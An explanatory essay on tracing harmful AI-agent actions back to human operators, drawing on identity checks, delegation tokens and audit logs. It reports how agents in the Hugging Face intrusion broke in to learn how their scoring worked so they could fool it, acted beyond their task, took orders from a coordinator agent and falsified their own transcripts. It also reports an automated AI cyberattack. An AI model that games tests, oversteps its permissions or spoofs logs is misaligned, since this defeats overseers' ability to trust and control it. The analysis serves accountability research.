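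In November 2026, Google's security researchers described what they believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out without any human involvement. They named the system behind it "exploit_agent". According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers because the code contained comments in Russian. Investigators also found a staging server, where attackers store tools and stolen data. The data on it pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as victims, but Google didn't name any person, group or state behind the attack.

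About 250 million people speak Russian, or roughly one in thirty people worldwide. If the operator certainly speaks Russian, the comments have a likelihood ratio of about 30 for any Russian speaker, which makes them stronger evidence than living near Ulbricht's café but much weaker evidence than the username "frosty". The real ratio is lower because Russian speakers are well represented among criminal hackers and anyone can ask a language model to write comments in Russian.

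One of the comments may be more revealing. It was an instruction to the system's user to put access keys in a configuration file rather than in a chat. This sounds like advice to somebody building the system by chatting with an AI model, and the model may well have written it. If so, the Russian may simply be the language the operator used with the model, which few people would think to disguise. An access key from the file would be a better lead, because the provider could match it to a customer account. Otto mentions no such match, and the system also used locally hosted models, which don't need a provider account.

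The evidence connects the attack to a particular set of software and a server, but it doesn't connect the server to a person. That is two of the five links, the same number as for MJ Rathbun, although Google had far better resources than Shambaugh.

Google also saw attackers use publicly available AI hacking tools against an aerospace organisation in the United States and organisations across Asia. Such tools are poor evidence of who used them because anyone can get them, as was true of the free wiki software in the case of Mark Karpeles. Google's researchers think automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave a lot of evidence. That should make attacks easier to notice and to link to one another, but additional log entries from a rented server may reveal nothing more about the person renting it.

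### How agents' traces differ from people's

Gary Alford found Ulbricht by following a username to an email address and then to a young man from Texas. An agent has no home town, school or old email account for an investigator to find, and a search for the name of one agent, MJ Rathbun, leads to a zoologist who died more than eighty years ago.

An agent also doesn't need to keep the same name. Ulbricht used "altoid" long enough for two of his posts, made nine months apart, to be connected. The wiki agents used 3,700 names in about six weeks, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the names how many agents there were. Agents can also take others' names, as the false moderators did, and people can pose as agents. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people posing as agents.

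Times of activity are less useful too. Ulbricht had to be online whenever he typed as Dread Pirate Roberts, but an agent keeps working while its operator is asleep, at work or on holiday. The times of the operator's own messages would be useful, but MJ Rathbun's operator sent those in a private conversation and described them as five to ten words long.

Agents do leave a great deal of text. In a commentary, the law firm Steptoe reports that Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from its logs, and suggests that the notes agents write could become evidence in lawsuits. Deleted text sometimes survives, as Ulbricht's forum post did. DSE wiki saved every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could reconstruct most of the pages that its administrator had removed.

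Agents also repeat themselves, which is how Wiedermann-Möller could find new sites so quickly. Repetition is good evidence that the same model wrote two posts, but poor evidence of who was running it. Suppose a phrase appears in one in 20 posts by agents using some model, and in one in 100,000 other posts. The phrase is then 5,000 times as likely to appear in a post if that model wrote it. But if OpenAI and a customer both run the model, their agents will use the phrase equally often, so finding it doesn't help show which of them ran the agent.

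Even unusual behaviour may not identify a company. Steptoe describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents, most of them using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, also turned a public web page into a message board. Anyone who assumed that only OpenAI's agents did this would have blamed the wrong company.

A habit that agents pick up from each other is better evidence of a connection between them than one that comes with the model. Mowshowitz thinks the wiki posts explain the origin of a "zz" prefix already known from the Hugging Face incident. A stranger's agent would be unlikely to invent the same prefix independently. But Von Arx and colleagues believe that different groups of agents were responsible for the two incidents, so a shared invention may show only that one group had somehow learned from the other. Once an invention is public, it loses most of its value as evidence,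 because any agent can copy it.

Investigators tracing an AI agent can question another copy of the same model, a method they never had for Ulbricht. Mowshowitz reports that the researchers found the message boards partly by asking Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for them if it went rogue. Alford had to guess where the owner of a new drug market would advertise. Investigators can use the model's answer to decide where to search, but not to identify the operator, because every customer's copy would give a similar answer.

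The best evidence of who an operator is will probably come from what they give their agent. Ordinary users connect agents to their email, calendar and files because agents aren't much use for everyday errands without them. Such an agent could put its operator's phone number in a restaurant booking, as Dana's did. MJ Rathbun's operator kept personal data off the agent's machine, so the agent could write for days without revealing it. This took some planning but not much expertise.

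A company can't easily hide its agents from its staff, even if the agents' instructions don't name the company. In the wiki case, employees visited the site from OpenAI-related addresses, and some of them talked to Reuters. Ulbricht had to lie to two friends that he had sold Silk Road, because they knew he had started it. An operator who works alone and runs an agent on a separate machine may be the only person who knows about it.

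## Identity checks on the people who run AI agents

Carl Force, the corrupt DEA agent on the Silk Road case, kept the keys to his encrypted messages with Dread Pirate Roberts to himself, so even the prosecutor he worked with couldn't read them. But to turn bitcoins into dollars, he needed companies that knew their customers' names, and those companies' records helped convict both him and Shaun Bridges of the Secret Service.

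Banks verify a customer's legal identity before or during service, which they call a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Several proposals would extend these checks to people who rent computing power or run AI agents. The case against Force and Bridges shows what such a check can do and how a law enforcement officer can get around it.

### How the money exposed two federal agents

On October 12, 2013, Force tried to open an account at Bitstamp, a Bitcoin exchange, with documents in the name of his DEA undercover identity. Bitstamp rejected them as not genuine. He then sent his real documents, and Bitstamp opened an account in his own name. *Criminal Complaint* (Gambaryan, 2015), the sworn statement of the tax investigator on the case, describes what happened next.

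Force's first withdrawal, about $34,000, went through. When he asked for about $96,000 more, Bitstamp wanted further information. He replied that he was a DEA agent who had learned about Bitcoin from the Silk Road case, and attached his résumé and a scan of his badge. This seems to have satisfied Bitstamp, which was still paying him in January. In April 2014 he requested another $80,000. Bitstamp noticed that he had been using Tor, blocked his account, and asked why he used it. Force said it was for privacy and wrote, "Don't particularly want NSA looking over my shoulder". A manager found this strange coming from a government official. On May 1 Bitstamp reported him under the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law on reporting suspicious financial activity. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco opened an investigation at about the same time.

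At that point, investigators knew only that Force, a DEA agent, had a lot of bitcoins. He claimed to have bought them at $4 each in early 2012, which was plausible because some people had bought bitcoins at that price then.

To show theft, Gambaryan started with the payments recorded on Silk Road's server. Dread Pirate Roberts had sent 525 bitcoins in four payments on August 4, 2013, thinking he was paying a corrupt official called Kevin, whom Force had invented. Force wrote in his official report that "DPR made no such payment." On the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger, Gambaryan could see the four payments come together at one address on September 1, stay there for almost four weeks, and then move to an account at another exchange, CampBX. The ledger didn't show whose account it was, but CampBX's records listed it under Carl Force's name.

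A second payment followed a similar route. A Silk Road user called French Maid had offered Dread Pirate Roberts inside information about the investigation, and signed the first message "Carl". Four hours later French Maid wrote again to apologise and say, "My name is Carla Sophia". The signature accidentally revealed Force's first name, a mistake as clumsy as Ulbricht's use of his Gmail address, but Carl is a common name. The payment was much better evidence. Dread Pirate Roberts paid French Maid 770 bitcoins in mid-September, and by the end of the month all 770 had reached Force's account at CampBX.

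Bridges used a company to receive the money. Less than three weeks after the thefts from Silk Road's users, he registered Quantum International Investments, and ten days later he opened an account for it at Fidelity, an American investment firm. Over the next three months, the account received nine transfers from Mt. Gox, each just under $100,000 and totaling about $820,000. The company name didn't hide much, because Fidelity had his Social Security number.

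The tracing was less complete here. Gambaryan followed at least 2,430 stolen bitcoins to Mt. Gox, but even at that spring's peak price of about $266, they would have been worth less than $650,000. Other evidence had to support the rest. For example, two days before the thefts, the Silk Road account that seems to have started them sent 60 bitcoins to a DEA account. Force asked Bridges to top up that account the same day.

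Force was sentenced to 78 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Silk Road Task Force Agent Sentenced To 78 Months In Prison*. Bridges got 71 months and had to forfeit more than $650,000, according to the department's *Former Secret Service Agent Sentenced to 71 Months*. He later got another 24 months for a further count of money laundering. In an affidavit for a later case, published among the *Twitter Hack Documents*, an investigator described the investigation of Force and Bridges as the first known in the US to identify Bitcoin money laundering by tracing coins on the blockchain.

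Investigators needed both the companies' identity records and the blockchain. Bitstamp had known Force's real name since October and paid him for months because his identity was genuine. The blockchain had shown the stolen coins moving since August, but only to addresses without names. Investigators could connect the coins to Force because the coins ended up at companies that had asked who their customer was.

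The checks also had a weakness that any scheme for AI agents would share. In late April 2014, while his account was under suspicion, Force asked for about $201,000. Bitstamp spoke to another federal agent, Bridges, about the request and then paid.

### What a check on an operator would involve

In the restaurant example, Dana's agent booked nine tables and cancelled none of them. Four kinds of company might have checked who was running it:

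| Who checks | What the check connects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Calls to the model, and the customer who pays for them | Open-weight models on the operator's own hardware |
| Computing provider | A rented server, and the customer who rents it | Agents on a home or office machine |
| Payment firm | A payment, and the owner of the card or account | Anything harmful that costs nothing |
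| Platform, such as a booking site | The agent's account there, and its owner | What the agent does on other sites |

A check by a computing provider would miss Dana, whose agent runs on an office machine. The model provider could identify the firm, but it would first have to match the restaurant's complaint to one account among millions. A booking site could do this more easily because it has records of both the booking and the account. But if every such site asked for a passport, many sites would soon hold copies of Dana's. It makes more sense for a few companies to check identities and for the others to rely on those checks.

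The most detailed proposal for AI is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). It would have computing providers collect a corporate customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and list of directors. Providers would also record the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of each "beneficial owner", meaning anyone who really controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. They would check all this against official registries and ask roughly what the computing power was for.

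For an agent, it is usually enough to know which person or company is responsible for the account. If the provider has verified Dana's firm, the restaurant can send its bill to the firm, so it doesn't matter much to the restaurant that three employees share the "events-team" password. The police would care much more about which employee used the account.

Force's case is a reason to repeat identity checks. His documents were real, and he aroused suspicion only when he moved large sums and gave peculiar answers. Egan and Heim similarly want providers to keep watching for customers who buy more computing power than they said they needed, or use it in a way that doesn't fit their stated purpose. For an agent account, a sensible trigger for another check might be a jump from one agent to a thousand, or several complaints from strangers in a week.

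Someone also has to decide how long to keep the records. American banks must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes. The US proposal of January 2024 on cloud customers, discussed below, would have required two. That may be too short for an investigation like the Silk Road one, since altoid's first posts were already 28 months old when Gary Alford found them, and he found them relatively early.

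The hardest choice is who may see the customer's name. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile to the government and keep records on the others in case an investigation needs them. That is reasonable for national security, but it doesn't help a restaurant, which has no investigator to request the records. A scheme meant to compensate victims would have to let them use the records, for example through a cheap court procedure, or by requiring the provider to forward a claim to its customer and hand over the name if the customer ignores it.

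### What is law, what is voluntary and what is only proposed

| Measure | Status | Whose identity it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Proposed by researchers | Customers training the largest models |
| US cloud-customer rule (January 2024) | Proposed by the government | Foreign customers of US cloud companies |
| US licence conditions for chips sent to China (January 2026) | Law | Remote users of the licensed chips |
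| US rule on remote access to chips (November 2026) | Law | Companies based in China and certain other countries, and their subsidiaries |
| Identity checks by AI companies | Voluntary | Some business customers |
| "Know your agent" schemes | Voluntary | Agents, and sometimes their users |

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It would apply above a threshold of total computation, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. They explicitly exclude the computing power used to run models after training. Neither Dana's agent nor MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, would come near the threshold. In a footnote, they consider an AI system that tries to acquire computing power for itself, perhaps to make copies. They write that providers should make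 sure whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. That check would be useful well below their threshold, since an agent doesn't need $50 million worth of computing to copy itself.

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 would have reached much smaller customers. It would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to identify their foreign customers, verify who they were, and record their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they connected from. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. The department had not finalized the rule by mid-2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting requirement, although the identity checks rested on a 2021 order.

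The government has gone further with export controls. For years, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could rent time on one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a legal analysis from Wiley (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network wasn't subject to export rules. A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

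Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule may still change, because the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

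An exporter can't easily comply with this rule without finding out who will use the data centre and who owns those users, though the rule doesn't require anyone to check passports, as a banking KYC law might. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), discussing earlier guidance, tells exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners wherever the customers operate. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) explicitly requires companies in China that receive certain chips under licence to run "rigorous" KYC procedures, so that unauthorised users can't reach the chips remotely.

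These requirements concern where large customers come from, so an American who rents one server to run a malicious agent could comply with all of them and stay anonymous.

China requires more of ordinary users. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, have required providers to verify users' real identities through a phone number, identity card or similar means.

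American AI companies have introduced some checks of their own. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a person's government identity document before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. This check probably comes closer than any other existing one to naming an agent's operator, but OpenAI introduced it voluntarily and can drop it, and customers who dislike it can go to a competitor.

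"Know your agent" is the industry's name for schemes that verify the agent as well as, or instead of, its user. In October 2025, Visa announced one called the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an approved agent signs its requests so that a shop can tell it from an unknown bot. This works well for purchases, because a bank has usually already checked the cardholder's identity. A free restaurant booking involves no card, but the restaurant could ask for one and charge $20 for every empty seat. It would then be paid without needing to know who Dana is. A deposit may be better than an identity check when the possible loss is small.

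Experts broadly agree that agents need some such identity. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, include "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) wanted minimum standards that work across platforms, and doubted that the industry would agree on good practice quickly. They also predicted that platforms will demand strict proof of identity if they are liable for what agents do. That seems right, so a liability law could spread identity checks without mentioning them. At present a booking site loses nothing when Dana's agent wastes eight tables, so it has little reason to check her identity.

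### What the banks' experience suggests

Banks have been checking customers for decades, with mixed results. Egan and Heim's account shows that companies don't do it properly until someone punishes them. Regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports.

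It also led to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people began splitting larger sums across days and accounts, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to try the same by dividing a large training project into pieces that each fall below the threshold. They want providers to share information to recognise when one customer holds several accounts, but American competition law may restrict this. Structuring would be even easier with agents, since a thousand small agents may be just as useful as one large customer account.

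Companies can hide their owners. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies. Almost half of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% didn't ask for any, although international standards already called for these checks. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. This is stronger evidence than a survey of compliance officers would be, because the firms didn't know they were being tested.

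In 2023, Egan and Heim expected a US rule to require companies to report their real owners to the Treasury from January 2024. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, so a cloud provider that wants to know who is behind a Delaware company has less help from the government than Egan and Heim expected.

The benefits are hard to measure. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the worldwide system has an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered. That is a dreadful result if the purpose of KYC is to take criminals' money away, but it's a poor measure of whether the checks help to identify people. The records that identified Force and Bridges would have been just as valuable to investigators if the two men had spent all the money. The estimate also leaves out criminals who never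 opened an account because they knew a bank would ask for their name, and nobody knows how many there are.

Egan and Heim cite estimated costs of $40.7 billion for American financial institutions in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The American figure, about $120 for every person in the country, comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance tools. It covers all work against financial crime, of which checking identities is only a part, so it does not measure the cost of checking AI customers.

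Egan and Heim think their scheme would be cheap because it would affect only a handful of very large customers, who already have the paperwork ready for their banks. This is convincing for training frontier models but not for running agents, whose operators include many individuals and small firms. If a model provider has ten million paying customers and an automated document check costs $2, checking everyone would cost $20 million, which a large AI company could afford. But if the provider also monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour, and its software wrongly flags one customer in a thousand each month, it has to review 10,000 innocent customers a month, some of whom will lose access to their accounts while they wait.

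### Innocent customers

The Force affidavit refers to one innocent customer as R.P. He was a self-employed actor in California with an account at CoinMKT, a small digital-currency exchange. In February 2014, CoinMKT noticed that R.P. had withdrawn $10,000 three times instead of $30,000 once, which looked like structuring. It asked its compliance expert, Carl Force, what to do. Force was still employed by the DEA and had invested about $110,000 worth of bitcoin in CoinMKT.

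Force told CoinMKT to freeze the account and ran R.P.'s name through a criminal database. A few days later the chief executive found that a fault in CoinMKT's software had been stopping customers from withdrawing more than $10,000 at a time, so R.P. had an innocent explanation. Force still moved about $297,000 of R.P.'s digital currency into his own account at Bitstamp.

This story shows nearly all the objections to KYC in practice. A harmless pattern looked suspicious, the customer lost access to his property before anyone heard his side, and the man with access to his records robbed him. Bridges may have misused official records too. After Bitstamp told Bridges that it was going to report Force, an analyst who worked with Bridges searched a restricted government database for reports on both men. Gambaryan suspected that Bridges had asked for the search.

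Companies should limit and log access to identity records, and require a second person to approve a seizure. Those measures might have saved R.P.'s money, but they wouldn't remove the risk that comes from having the records at all. From 2007, for example, South Korean law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two popular sites with the same owner. The country's Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, finding that it restricted free speech and hadn't noticeably reduced illegal posts.

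The Korean law applied to people who wanted to comment, and a check on agent operators could be much narrower. But many people have good reasons to use an agent anonymously. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might have one search for flats and contact landlords. A whistleblower might have one compare a company's accounts with its public statements. If they had to show a passport first, some of them wouldn't go ahead, and nobody would know. Others would be unable to, because hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and a company may not accept the documents that other people have.

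Part of the answer is to check fewer people. Someone who asks an agent to summarise documents can't do much harm to strangers, and a payment card is probably enough identification for someone who runs one agent to book restaurants. It would be reasonable to reserve full identity checks for customers who run many agents or want models with strong hacking abilities. Some victims would then have no identifiable person to sue, but most of their losses would be small, and deposits can cover those.

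Providers can also limit what they learn about the customers they do check. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company already bills by the hour for each chip, so it can tell when a customer nears the threshold without reading the customer's code or data. They admit that this won't always reveal what the customer is doing. Some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to read the code or data.

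### Names that only a legal order reveals

With cryptography, a website can learn that somebody has verified the operator without learning who the operator is. David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described the basic tool, the group signature, in 1991. Any member of a group can sign a message on the group's behalf. Anyone can check that a member signed it, but only a designated "opener" can find out which member.

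For Dana it might work like this:

1. Dana's firm proves its identity once, to a bank or a government office, and receives a digital credential.
2. The agent uses the credential to sign each booking.
3. The restaurant checks the signature and learns that a verified customer stands behind the booking, but gets no name.
4. When nobody turns up, the restaurant takes the signed booking to a court.
5. If the court agrees, it orders the opener to reveal the firm's name.

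The restaurant would have no passport copies for a thief to steal, and the woman looking for flats could contact landlords without telling them who she was. A version of the credential could also give each customer a random tag that stays the same on any one website. A booking site would then see that nine reservations for one Friday came from the same customer, and could refuse the last eight without going to court or learning the customer's name.

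This protects better against theft from ordinary websites than against governments. Whoever issues the credentials still has a list of everyone who holds one, and whoever can open signatures is in the same position as Force at CoinMKT. Designers can divide the opening key among several institutions, such as a court, a regulator and a privacy organisation, so that all of them must take part to open a signature. One person in Force's position couldn't then open one alone. But dividing the key wouldn't protect a dissident in a country where the government controls all three institutions.

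If getting a legal order to open the signature and identify the signer takes a lawyer and six months, the restaurant probably won't seek one over such a small loss. The credential would then protect Dana's firm from paying about as well as a false name would.

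## Audit trails that connect an agent's action to a person

An identity check can show that an account belongs to Dana's firm, but not whether Dana or her agent made the nine bookings, or what she had told the agent to do. Answering those questions requires an audit trail. The logs that most companies already keep are a poor substitute because they often record an agent's actions under its user's name.

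### Why ordinary logs confuse agents with their users

Suppose Dana gives the agent her password for the firm's email, and the agent sends a message at 14:02. The mail server records that Dana's account sent it, exactly as it would if she had typed the message herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls this impersonation. It proposes replacing impersonation with delegation, in which an agent proves that it is acting for Dana but remains distinguishable from her.

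Shared access keys cause a similar problem. If five agents use the same key, a log may show which key was used for a request but not which agent used it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them use credentials meant for humans.

The usual way to delegate is OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. Dana logs in to the calendar service herself and approves the request. The service then gives the app a token, which works as a limited pass, so the app never gets her password. A token designed for delegation can contain:

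- the person on whose behalf the agent is acting (Dana)
- the agent that is acting
- what the agent may do
- when the permission runs out

A service that logs this token with each request can later show that the agent acted and that Dana had authorised that kind of action. South thinks this works well inside one organisation but may fall short when agents move between companies, keep running long after the user has left, or serve several people at once. Agents that operate a web browser can bypass the system, because they click buttons on pages where Dana has already logged in.

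Even a perfect token doesn't show what Dana wanted. South points out that pressing a button in ordinary software leaves a clear record of intent. An agent may instead get a long email thread with "please sort this out" at the top, and has to work out how much authority that gives it. An audit trail therefore needs to record the instruction as well as the permission.

### The parts of an audit trail

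Chan, Kolt and colleagues made an early proposal for identifying individual agents in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They would give an ID to each "instance", roughly one chat session with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that particular plane's maintenance history. The model's name isn't enough, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently if their users gave different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

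Each ID would consist of a unique string and some attributes, such as safety documents, past incidents, or the instance that created this one. The last matters most for attribution. If an agent makes a hundred copies of itself to run an influence campaign, an investigator who catches one copy could follow the link back to the original, a link the FBI agents didn't have in the hypothetical case of the seventeen copies.

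IDs are only useful if people can't fake them. Ordinary web encryption prevents anyone from altering an ID on its way to the recipient, and a digital signature prevents anyone from forging one in a respectable company's name. It is harder to stop someone from copying a genuine ID and attaching it to their own agent, because the signature on the copy is still valid. To prevent this, an agent's software has to tie the ID cryptographically to each thing the agent sends.

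Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact people, and they wanted services to keep admitting agents without IDs. They thought an ID should include the user's identity only when the stakes were high, and that perhaps only government authorities should see that information.

In later work, Otsuka and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "the agent's identity", which can refer to the model, the configured agent, the running process or the authority that somebody has delegated to it. The tools for identifying running processes are the most mature. They issue each process a short-lived certificate, which proves that a trusted program is making the request but not what the program will do next. *AICID* (2026) proposes permanent identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each identifier would have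 a public record that includes the model, its version and the human operator linked to it. Publishing the operator's name would suit a scientist who wants credit much more than it would suit Dana.

Permissions should shrink each time an agent passes them on. If Dana lets her agent spend $50 by Friday, it may let a helper spend $10 by Thursday, but not $500. Without this rule, Otsuka and colleagues warn, an agent could collect powers that no human gave it. Narrow permissions also make investigations easier, since a token that works for one task for one hour leaves little to search. But someone has to approve these permissions, and South expects users to face thousands of requests and start approving them by reflex. If Dana does this, a record that she pressed "Allow" is weak evidence that she decided anything.

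Signed web requests connect an agent's action to the software that sent it. The software signs details such as the address and time of each request, much as Dread Pirate Roberts signed messages with PGP. Including the time stops an eavesdropper from recording a valid request and sending it again next week.

The logs themselves need protection from people, and agents, with a motive to change them. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

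fingerprint of entry n = H(text of entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

If Dana's firm secretly rewrites entry 40, the fingerprints from entry 40 onwards no longer match. The firm could recalculate them all, so it also has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, perhaps once an hour. A rewritten log's fingerprint would then differ from the outsider's copy. This protects entries from later changes, but not from being false to begin with.

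### A false accusation by a hired agent

Suppose Dana's dinner finally takes place. On Monday she tells her agent, which I'll call the assistant, to post a review of the restaurant.

The assistant hires another agent, the writer, from a copywriting company. The writer posts on a review site that all twelve guests got food poisoning. Nobody was ill, but the restaurant starts losing bookings and wants to know who accused it.

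If every company keeps proper records, they look like this:

| Company | Record it would hold |
|---|---|
| Review site | The post, its time, and the signed request with the writer's ID and token |
| Copywriting company | The assistant's order and token, and the writer's instructions and drafts |
| Provider of the writer's model | The writer's model calls, under the copywriting company's account |
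| Dana's firm | Dana's instruction, the permission she gave, and the order the assistant sent |
| Provider of the assistant's model | The assistant's model calls, under the firm's account |

The restaurant's lawyer starts with the post and works backwards. The review site's record leads to the writer, the copywriting company's record leads to the assistant, and the firm's record leads to Dana. The lawyer can also compare the texts. If the order asked for a review that mentioned slow service, and food poisoning first appears in the writer's draft, the writer made it up.

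Suppose the copywriting company deletes orders after 30 days, and the lawyer writes to it on day 40. The review site can still show that the writer posted the accusation, but the copywriting company can no longer connect the writer to the assistant. Dana's firm still has a record of ordering a review, but the lawyer has no reason to ask the firm, because no record on the restaurant's side mentions it. The provider of the writer's model had to process the order and may still have a copy.

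The missing order also hurts the copywriting company, which can no longer show whether the accusation came from its own agent or from the customer.

One remedy is to record the whole chain in the token. A 2020 extension to OAuth allows a token to list earlier actors, so the writer's token could show that the writer was acting for the assistant, which was acting for Dana. The review site would then have a copy of the chain, and the lawyer could find Dana without the copywriting company's help. But the extension treats the earlier actors as background information, and Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for verifying a chain with several handovers. The token also wouldn't show who thought of the food poisoning claim, since it contains names and permissions but not the instructions.

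### The Hugging Face intrusion from outside and inside

Investigators have published findings from both the operator's and the victim's records of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, so the case tests how much more an operator's records can show.

Hugging Face used its log of the agents' actions to work out how they got in, which credentials they touched and which actions were decoys. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, the company still didn't know which model the agents ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one.

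OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about it on July 16. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The stolen credentials linked the two investigations, as a shared identifier would. An official agent ID might have linked them sooner, but agents breaking into a server would be unlikely to have presented one.

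OpenAI then let two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examine its records over six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could answer questions that Hugging Face couldn't:

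| Question | Hugging Face's log | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Unknown | About 95% an unreleased research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| How many agents? | A "swarm", with no count of agents | About 700 |
| What were their instructions? | Unknown | To solve a hacking exercise using only a specified vulnerability |
| Why attack Hugging Face? | Unknown | Mainly to learn how the exercise was scored |

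The transcripts also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were after the test solutions. The transcripts showed that many agents already believed their task was impossible, often correctly, and were mainly trying to learn enough about the scoring to fool it. They also wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its behaviour, but it is fairly good evidence of motive when hundreds of agents give similar reasons and act on them.

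The records also showed agents giving each other orders. One coordinator agent sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. This chain resembles the one from Dana to the writer, except that it leads back to an agent that no person had authorised to give orders.

To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Some transcripts had gaps, though, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset.

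More worryingly, at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. Agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. In one transcript, an agent seems to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause. The investigators found only small, obvious tests like this, but acknowledged that they might have missed subtler ones. A hash chain would only have preserved these false entries. Preventing them requires recording commands where the agents can't tamper with the record.

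The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do much of the reading. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The investigators also needed the permission of OpenAI, which supplied the data, set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any important removals. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and open the worst ones to independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For now, if an agent's operator refuses to allow an investigation, the victim would have to rely on a court or regulator.

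### What the law requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have automatic logging built in. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this requirement applies from December 2, 2027 for systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for systems in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the requirement in a law that took effect on July 27, 2026.

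Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

Article 12 is mainly about safety, so the logs must help people notice risks and monitor the system. It specifies minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a record of who gave an instruction. Writing restaurant reviews isn't on the high-risk list, so these rules wouldn't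 have required anyone to keep the order for Dana's review.

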